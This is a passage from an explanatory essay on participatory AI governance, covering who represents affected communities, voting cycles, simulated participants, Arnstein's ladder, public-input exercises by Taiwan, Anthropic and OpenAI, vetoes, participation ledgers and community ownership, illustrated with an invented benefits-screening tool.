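Recruiting through personal networks also means inviting the same people repeatedly. A nonprofit worker interviewed by Kim and colleagues made cold calls to avoid always talking to "the same people with the same interests". The same worker worried that community groups might lack the capacity to take part, and that asking them might be an unfair burden. Taking part may not be worth the effort, since three of the five researchers said that nonprofits were no longer using the algorithms built for them. Some partners had, however, gained funding or better data practices from the work.

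The work can be harder for activists. Katie, a former data labeller in Ajmani and colleagues' study, began campaigning after a task tagging photographs of border crossings, and said that speaking out took a lot of time and energy. Fiona set up a support group for fellow moderators who had nightmares and suicidal thoughts. Both described speaking at research conferences as a good experience, so that is no reason to stop inviting people like them. But a society that depends on harmed people to explain the harm gives them extra work.

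Neither study measured how often organisations approach the same people, so the size of the problem is unknown. Some remedies would still take little effort. Several agencies can share the results of one consultation, and each can tell participants what it changed as a result. Researchers can also record refusals, as Kim and colleagues recommend, because a group that keeps declining may be short of time or may distrust the institution asking.

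Salkin adds that a representative from outside the group is sometimes the better choice. Claimants may ask for one, or find the work too burdensome. Revealing that they belong to the group may also put them in danger, as it might for someone with a stigmatised illness. A lawyer or charity worker could then speak for them. The outsider would fail the test of likeness, so the tests of authorisation and accountability matter more.

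### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose the agency has avoided all these problems and every applicant accepts its panel, which has three subgroups of equal size. The panel must choose whether to deploy the tool as it is (D), revise it (R) or scrap it (S).

| Subgroup | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who need money quickly | Deploy | Revise | Scrap |
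| Applicants with fluctuating illnesses | Revise | Scrap | Deploy |
| Applicants worried about privacy | Scrap | Deploy | Revise |

The third subgroup ranks revision last because it expects the developers to demand more medical records. Every member has a clear and reasonable order of preference. Now compare the options in pairs:

- Deploy beats revise, because the first and third subgroups prefer it.
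- Revise beats scrap, because the first and second subgroups prefer it.
- Scrap beats deploy, because the second and third subgroups prefer it.

Each majority is two to one, and together they form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French philosopher who described it. Whichever option the agency chooses, two-thirds of the panel would prefer a particular alternative.

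The person who sets the agenda can therefore pick the winner, because the option held back until the second vote always wins. If the panel votes first between deploy and revise, deploy wins and then loses to scrap. If it starts with revise and scrap, revise wins and then loses to deploy. If it starts with scrap and deploy, scrap wins and then loses to revise. An official who wanted the tool could start with revise and scrap, then truthfully report that claimants had chosen deployment by two votes to one.

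Any voting method that treats the subgroups and the options equally must produce a tie, because each option is the first choice of one subgroup, the second choice of another and the last choice of the third. The agency could break the tie with a rule, such as keeping the present system unless some new option beats all the others. That rule might be a sensible precaution, but it favours scrapping the tool, so somebody has to justify it.

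Deliberation can help if a ranking is based on a mistake. For example, the developers might show the third subgroup that revision needs no extra medical records. If that subgroup then prefers revise to deploy, revise beats both alternatives and the circle disappears. Deliberation can also lead everyone to see revision as a compromise between the other two options. If nobody ranks the compromise last, the three options can't form a circle.

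But deliberation can't guarantee this. The third subgroup may be right about the records, or may want the agency to stop scoring people altogether. A skilled chair could also produce agreement by tiring people out. The agency should therefore record the rankings before and after the discussion, along with the reasons people gave for changing them.

Changing the options put to a vote has similar limits. Someone might propose using the tool only for applicants who opt in, with a prompt human decision for everyone else. If all three subgroups prefer that, the new option solves a real problem, but it might also become part of the circle of majority preferences. Removing an option only hides the disagreement. If the ballot offered only deploy and revise, a clear majority would choose deploying, even though two-thirds of all voters would have preferred scrapping the tool to deploying it.

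Majority preferences probably don't usually form a circle. If people ranked three options at random, a large group would produce a circle about 9% of the time, and people who share information and interests don't rank at random. The paradox is a poor reason not to consult anyone, but it does mean that an agency can't assume a community has a collective preference, even when every member has clear preferences.

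### Language models in place of participants

Recruitment is slow and tires people out, so some researchers and companies have tried using language models to simulate participants. A developer could tell a model to answer as a 50-year-old claimant with multiple sclerosis, then repeat the request for thousands of other invented people. This costs little and exposes nobody to distressing material.

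In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested whether language models can stand in for members of demographic groups. They compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities. For some groups, the models' answers were closer to what outsiders imagine members would say than to what members said themselves. The models also gave a narrower range of answers than real members did. Wang and colleagues found ways to reduce these faults but not to remove them.

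The second fault matters most for a panel. Suppose 60% of claimants with a certain illness want the tool and 40% don't. If a model gives the most likely answer each time, all 100 simulated claimants will be in favour, and the community will look unanimous to the developer. In the example of the three subgroups, a model asked what "claimants" want could give one option as the definite answer even though the claimants have no collective choice.

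The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may imitate people better. A developer could find out only by comparing them with real members of the group, and would have to repeat the comparison as opinions changed. Agreement between models would not be enough, because the two automated judges in the Samiksha study agreed with each other more than either agreed with people.

Even an accurate imitation only predicts what people would say. Claimants did not authorise the model, can't remove it, and may never learn that it was used to represent them. A developer can reasonably use simulated claimants to find confusing questions before a workshop, or to suggest objections that the organisers have missed. But reporting the simulated answers as consultation is *participation-washing*, because no claimant gave them.

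### Experts represent someone too

Questions about who belongs to a community, who speaks for it and what it wants also apply to expert panels. Defenders of these panels may cite such questions as a reason to leave communities out, since a committee of specialists looks simpler. But the people AI systems affect did not choose the European Commission's expert group and could not remove its members. They have trouble applying even the test of accountability to the drafters of Europe's technical standards, because it is hard to find out who employs them.

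Elite capture can also affect expert groups, because large firms can spare staff for years of meetings, which small charities can seldom do. Experts' majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three equal factions of statisticians ranked three measures of fairness in the same pattern as the claimants ranked their three options, the order in which the chair held the votes would decide which measure became the standard.

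The usual defence of experts is that they report facts and so don't represent anybody. This holds for an auditor who measures how often the benefits tool wrongly flags eligible applicants, since measuring takes skill and independence, not a mandate from applicants. But if the auditor adds that the rate is acceptable, applicants can fairly ask who authorised the auditor to decide that.

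## How much power affected people should have over the decision

If the benefits agency finds representatives whom most claimants accept, it still has to decide how much power to give them. It could ask for their comments, let them block the tool, or hand them the whole project. Researchers usually compare such options on a scale from American city planning.

### Arnstein's ladder

In the late 1960s the US government's Model Cities programme paid cities to improve poor neighbourhoods, and required them to give residents "access" to the decisions. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the programme, thought that most cities gave residents meetings instead of power. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, sorted what officials offered into eight rungs:

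| Rung | What residents can do |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the seats, or a veto |
| 6. Partnership | Share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Advise from a few seats while officials decide |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions |
| 3. Informing | Receive information |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to correct their own supposed failings |
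| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to a plan |

On her ladder of citizen participation, Arnstein calls rungs 1 and 2 nonparticipation, rungs 3 to 5 tokenism, and rungs 6 to 8 citizen power. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, an official told 300 residents that they were taking part in planning, then asked for a show of hands for and against a health clinic. In surveys elsewhere, poor mothers asked for playgrounds without knowing that free health insurance might be an option. In both cases people could give their views, but officials had chosen the questions.

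Consultation can improve a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shops gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But the planners did not have to listen, which is why Arnstein ranks consultation low on her ladder of participation.

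Arnstein admitted that the ladder is a simplification, because officials do not all want the same thing, and neither do residents. It also ranks arrangements only by how much power residents have, so a higher rung does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

### What AI projects let people decide

In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) placed recent research on the ladder and found that most of it informed or consulted people. Many papers were so vague that it was hard to tell how much power participants had.

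*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) examines 80 papers that report using participatory methods to design an AI system. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight let them shape the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them influence the model, for example by choosing its inputs or its cut-off. None let them decide against using AI. Eighteen projects went back to the same participants more than once.

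The search partly explains that last result, because a project that ended with people rejecting AI would probably not have led to a paper about designing an AI system. But Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, who confirmed that discussion often covered only how an organisation would use AI, not whether it would. One said that "participatory" could mean two hours of someone's time, and thought this was better than nothing.

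A newer collection, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), looks quite different. It classes 39 of its 131 projects as led by communities and only six as public consultation. It includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it can't show how common such projects are. Even in this favourable sample, people took part in training the model in only 16 projects, compared with 85 where they helped define the problem.

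### Participation-washing

Two hours of consultation may be enough to find a confusing label on a screen. It becomes misleading if the organisation then presents it as approval. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this danger "participation washing" and distinguish three kinds of participation that organisations can confuse:

- Participation as *work*: people label images, moderate content or solve the puzzles that websites use to block bots, and so help to build or improve AI. They should be able to consent or decline, and should receive pay.
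- Participation as *consultation*: designers ask people for their views in short projects. The process has to suit the particular setting and reach the right people.
- Participation as *justice*: designers and communities work together over a long period to deal with the causes of harm, including by giving people some means of redress.

Suppose the agency pays ten claimants to rate the benefits tool's explanations, then announces that it "designed the tool with claimants". The pay may be fair and the ratings useful, but the agency is presenting paid work as a partnership. An outsider could check the announcement by asking what the claimants were allowed to change and what changed because of them.

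Sloane and colleagues also include activism under participation as justice, and mention a tenants' association in Brooklyn. Its members had no formal veto and had not been invited to a design workshop. They fought their landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrances to their buildings, and the landlord dropped it in 2019.

The researchers doubt that companies can make genuinely just AI products, because companies profit by selling one product in many places without paying for new consultation in each. This incentive is real, but the researchers overstate its effect, since a public agency could refuse to buy a product unless the contract let local people stop its use.

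### Public input in Taiwan, at Anthropic and at OpenAI

Governments and AI companies have also asked members of the public to help write rules. The following three exercises are among the best known:

| | Taiwan, 2024 | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 447 people who matched the population by age, education, region and occupation | About 1,000 US adults, selected to resemble the population | More than 1,000 people in various countries |
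| Method | Discussion in groups of ten | Online votes on statements, which participants could add to | Ranking a model's possible answers and giving reasons |
| What changed | Laws on scam adverts | An experimental model and, later, one principle for Claude | Parts of the rules for OpenAI's models |
| Who had the final say | Parliament | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Audrey Tang describes the first in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025). AI-generated adverts were defrauding people in Taiwan, including one in which a fake Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, gave investment advice in Mandarin. The government, in which Tang was digital minister, sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers to find participants. Tang reports that parliament unanimously supported new laws within months and that the adverts had disappeared by 2025.

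This account comes from someone who helped run the exercise, and it does not separate the effect of the assembly from that of the laws, which parliament might have passed anyway. Only one person took part for roughly every 450 messages sent. People who already cared about online fraud may have been more likely to join, and matching participants to the population by age or region doesn't correct for that. The assembly also considered how to regulate adverts, not how an AI model should behave.

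Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website for voting on short statements. The software sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers then favoured statements that both groups supported, merged similar ones, and turned the results into a constitution.

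To find statements with support in both groups, they multiplied each group's level of agreement. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 30% of the other would score 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. One with 65% support in both would score 0.42 and rank higher. The rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it favours uncontroversial principles.

About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public version performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less social bias. This is good evidence that public input doesn't have to make a model worse. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

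For *Collective alignment*, participants ranked several answers to the same sensitive question. OpenAI compared their rankings with those implied by the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and turned the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some and turned down or postponed others. For example, it kept its limits on political messages aimed at particular groups, although participants were more willing to allow them. OpenAI published the proposals it had turned down and its reasons, which made the process more than a way to collect suggestions, but participants could not appeal.

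All three exercises were advisory. Taiwanese voters can, however, remove the politicians who made the final decision, while participants in the other two exercises had no similar power over Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The public and the people most affected

These exercises tried to reflect the general public, but Data & Society (2023) defines public participation as influence, including decision-making power, for the people "most likely to be affected" by a system. In a representative sample of 1,000, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about ten members. The scoring rule in Anthropic's exercise might not protect such a group, because it balances two groups with different voting patterns. People with a rare illness could be spread across both and outvoted in each.

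The disability principle shows that a sample of the general public can produce rules that protect a minority. But supporting disability rights in general is easier than knowing that a benefits tool should not penalise someone because their condition varies from day to day.

The general public has a strong claim to help set rules for a chatbot that almost anyone might use, or rules against fraud that could hit anyone with a phone. Its claim to judge the details of a benefits tool is weaker, because most people will never apply for the benefits. Taxpayers have a say in the scheme's cost, but they can exercise it by voting for the legislature that sets the budget.

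### Advice that requires an answer

An advisory panel would give claimants the least power of three possible arrangements. The agency would have to publish the panel's objections and respond to each one before buying or launching the tool.

The best argument for this arrangement is that one body stays responsible for the decision. The agency, unlike a panel, has to treat claimants with different illnesses fairly, keep to its budget and obey the law, and voters or courts can hold it to account if it fails. The agency also has to reply in public, which makes it harder to ignore an awkward point and lets a journalist or judge use a poor reply against it. The arrangement is cheap, and it would give claimants more say than the AI Act, which does not require an authority to consult them.

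Its weakness is that the agency can answer every objection and still go ahead, much as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. Many people expect this. OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* cites a 2023 survey in which, on average, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation.

An agency's reply is worth more if someone else can judge it. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* proposes three conditions under which the public can effectively challenge AI companies: the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and access to independent information. For the benefits tool, claimants might have a budget to hire their own statistician and a right to take an inadequate reply to an ombudsman. Deloitte's work on Smart Check cost €35,000, so a second opinion would not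 be a great burden on a project of that size.

### A veto

A veto would let claimants' representatives stop the tool even if the agency disagreed. Arnstein classifies a citizens' veto as delegated power, the second-highest rung on her ladder of citizen participation.

The case for giving affected people the power to say no rests largely on bargaining. If they can only advise, the agency loses little by refusing a reasonable request, but if they can block the decision, it has to find terms they will accept. Philadelphia's officials discovered this when they asked community leaders to endorse a Model Cities application of more than 400 pages that the leaders had not helped write. The leaders threatened a protest, won two weeks to study the document, and rewrote the section on residents' powers. Their organisation gained five of the 11 seats on the policy committee. Officials could not send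 a plan to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences.

It also seems morally fair to require claimants' agreement if the agency saves money by exposing them to a serious risk, but their agreement means little if they can't refuse.

A group with a veto can also block something that helps other people. In the invented example, the benefits tool wrongly flags 160 eligible applicants in Group A and 80 in Group B. Suppose officials working without it wrongly flag 120 in Group A and 180 in Group B. Group A has good reason to veto the tool, which would harm 40 more of its members. But without the tool, 100 more people in Group B would be wrongly flagged.

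Giving Group B a veto as well would not help, because a veto can only stop a change, and each additional veto makes the existing process harder to replace. If four groups each accepted 80% of worthwhile changes and decided independently, only about 41% of those changes would get past all four. The existing process may be worse than the proposed one. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own, so vetoing Smart Check would not have given applicants fair treatment.

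These problems are serious for a permanent veto but less so for a temporary one. Claimants could, for example, block the tool for six months while an independent body ran the same tests on it and the existing process. The elected council or the legislature would then decide in public. Philadelphia's arrangement was somewhat similar, because federal law gave the city council the final say. In this example, a delay would still harm Group B.

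### The Participation Ledger

A veto used once, before launch, gives no protection against a later update. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "Participation Ledger", a shared record that connects what people contribute to later changes in an AI system. Mushkani explains it with a tool that draws possible designs for public spaces:

1. At a workshop, participants notice that pictures of a waterfront promenade leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records the complaint, along with the terms of consent and payment.
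2. The developers change the tool, record what they changed, and link the change to the complaint.
3. They add a test, consisting of fixed requests for pictures and the participants' own guide to scoring them.
4. The first version passes, so the city turns on the picture generator. An updated version later fails the same test.
5. A "steward", someone authorised to act for the community, issues a "Capability Voucher". This pauses the picture generator until the developers have fixed the fault and the tool passes again.
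6. The people who contributed the test earn "Participation Credits", which the city can convert into payment.

The ledger also makes tampering easier to detect. Each entry has a code calculated from its contents, which can include the previous entry's code. If someone rewrites an old complaint, the codes no longer match. But the codes can't reveal a complaint that nobody entered, and the links show only which changes developers say they made in response to which people.

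The voucher is a limited veto that binds only organisations that have agreed to it. A city could program its own system to block the release of any version that fails the test, or put the same condition in its contract with the supplier. Mushkani checked the published documents of four urban AI projects and found that only one properly reported how it paid people, and none fully traced contributions to particular changes. The ledger would fill those gaps, but no public body has yet shown that it works in practice.

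The ledger's main attraction for the benefits tool is that claimants' test cases would run again whenever the supplier changed the software, so their knowledge would still be used after the workshop. The ledger is much less suited to an objection to scoring claimants at all, because the tool could not answer that objection by passing a test. Mushkani also acknowledges that organisations might fill in every field without giving up any power.

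### Community ownership and the Right to AI

With advice or a veto, people can only respond to a system that someone else has proposed. If a community owned the system, it could choose the system's purpose. For instance, claimants might build a tool that helps people complete their applications instead of one that looks for reasons to doubt them. Owners can also prevent later misuse, as Te Hiku Media does by limiting who may use its Māori speech tools and for what.

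Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, make the broadest case for this kind of control. They argue that AI has become part of society's infrastructure, and that everyone whose life it shapes should have a right to help govern it. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that residents should shape their city instead of leaving it to planners and markets. They give four reasons:

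- decisions that affect the public need the public's involvement to be legitimate;
- systems built from general data can overlook minorities;
- a few companies should not control what people come to know and believe;
- people collectively produce the data that AI learns from.

One framework has four levels of control. At the first, consumers can only send feedback. Companies lead the systems at the second level, governments lead them at the third, and citizens control them at the fourth. Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises fit the second level. At the fourth, citizens might own the training data through a cooperative and oversee a system through an assembly. Experts would still set technical requirements in fields such as medicine and aviation, but the community would decide the overall aims.

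The argument from infrastructure supports public control better than it supports local ownership. Few people want each neighbourhood to run its own electricity grid, and an elected government may represent more of the people affected than a cooperative with a few hundred members. The proposal is more convincing as a case for combining several kinds of control, which Mushkani and colleagues also favour. Local bodies could then adapt systems within national rules.

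Owning a large general model is expensive. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, note that training one can cost more than a billion dollars, and think that no community process can realistically overcome that barrier. They concentrate on systems that people adapt from such models. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an adaptation project in Montreal, where 30 community organisations spent two years helping to adapt an image generator to local ideas of inclusive public space. In 2,100 later judgments, residents preferred the adapted model 700 times, preferred the original 300 times and were neutral 1,100 times. The work had improved the model, but often not enough for residents to prefer it.

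A community that adapts someone else's model also depends on the supplier, who may change or withdraw the model. The community can avoid this by keeping a copy of an openly released model, but someone has to maintain that copy. Arnstein reported a similar worry in 1969, that poor communities might gain control without enough money to succeed. Philadelphia's residents could negotiate partly because their organisation received more than $20,000 a month, worth well over $150,000 today, to pay its own planners and organisers.

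For a public benefit, it would also be wrong for claimants to own the whole project, because they would be deciding how to check their own claims on other people's money. They could still own part of it, such as the test cases and the personal stories behind them, and license these to the agency on condition that it used them only to find faults in the tool.

### Exposure to harm and the chance to opt out

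One way to choose between these arrangements is to give people more power the more a system can harm them and the harder it is to avoid. People who can leave already have some power, because someone who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another and the company loses a customer. A benefits applicant who dislikes the agency's tool has no other agency to go to, so a formal say would make up for the missing choice.

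This idea has a precedent in workplaces. Elmqvist and colleagues describe how Scandinavian trade unions and researchers developed participatory design in the 1970s, when employers were bringing in computers that threatened skilled jobs. Workers could seldom avoid the computers without quitting, but through their unions they could influence how employers used them.

How much power affected people should have depends on both how much the system could harm them and whether they can avoid it. A tool that sorts an agency's incoming letters may be unavoidable, but if a mistake causes only a day's delay, an advisory role is probably enough. An optional app that suggests doses of medicine could do great harm, but people can refuse it. They need strict safety rules and honest information more than a collective veto, which would take the app away from those who want it. The benefits tool can leave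 people without income, and they cannot avoid it, so they have the strongest claim to the power to stop it, at least temporarily.

The rule is harder to apply when two exposed groups have opposing interests. Parents in Allegheny County can't opt out of its screening tool, and they could lose their children because of a mistake. But a child in danger can't opt out either, and may have even more to lose. An interviewee who had worked on a social welfare project told Delgado and colleagues that children "don't have any agency" in such decisions because they can't legally make them. If parents had a veto, they could decide how much risk children had to bear. It would be safer to let either parents or independent advocates for children demand a pause and an outside review.

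Somebody also has to judge how exposed people are to harm. An agency that wants a tool has reason to call nine weeks without payment an inconvenience, and its opponents have reason to exaggerate. Some facts are easy to check, such as how long people go without money, whether the agency repays what they lost, and whether they can get a decision from a person instead. The agency can also change these facts. If it offered every applicant a human caseworker on request, with no delay or penalty, people who distrusted the tool could avoid it, and they would have a much weaker case for stopping others from using it.
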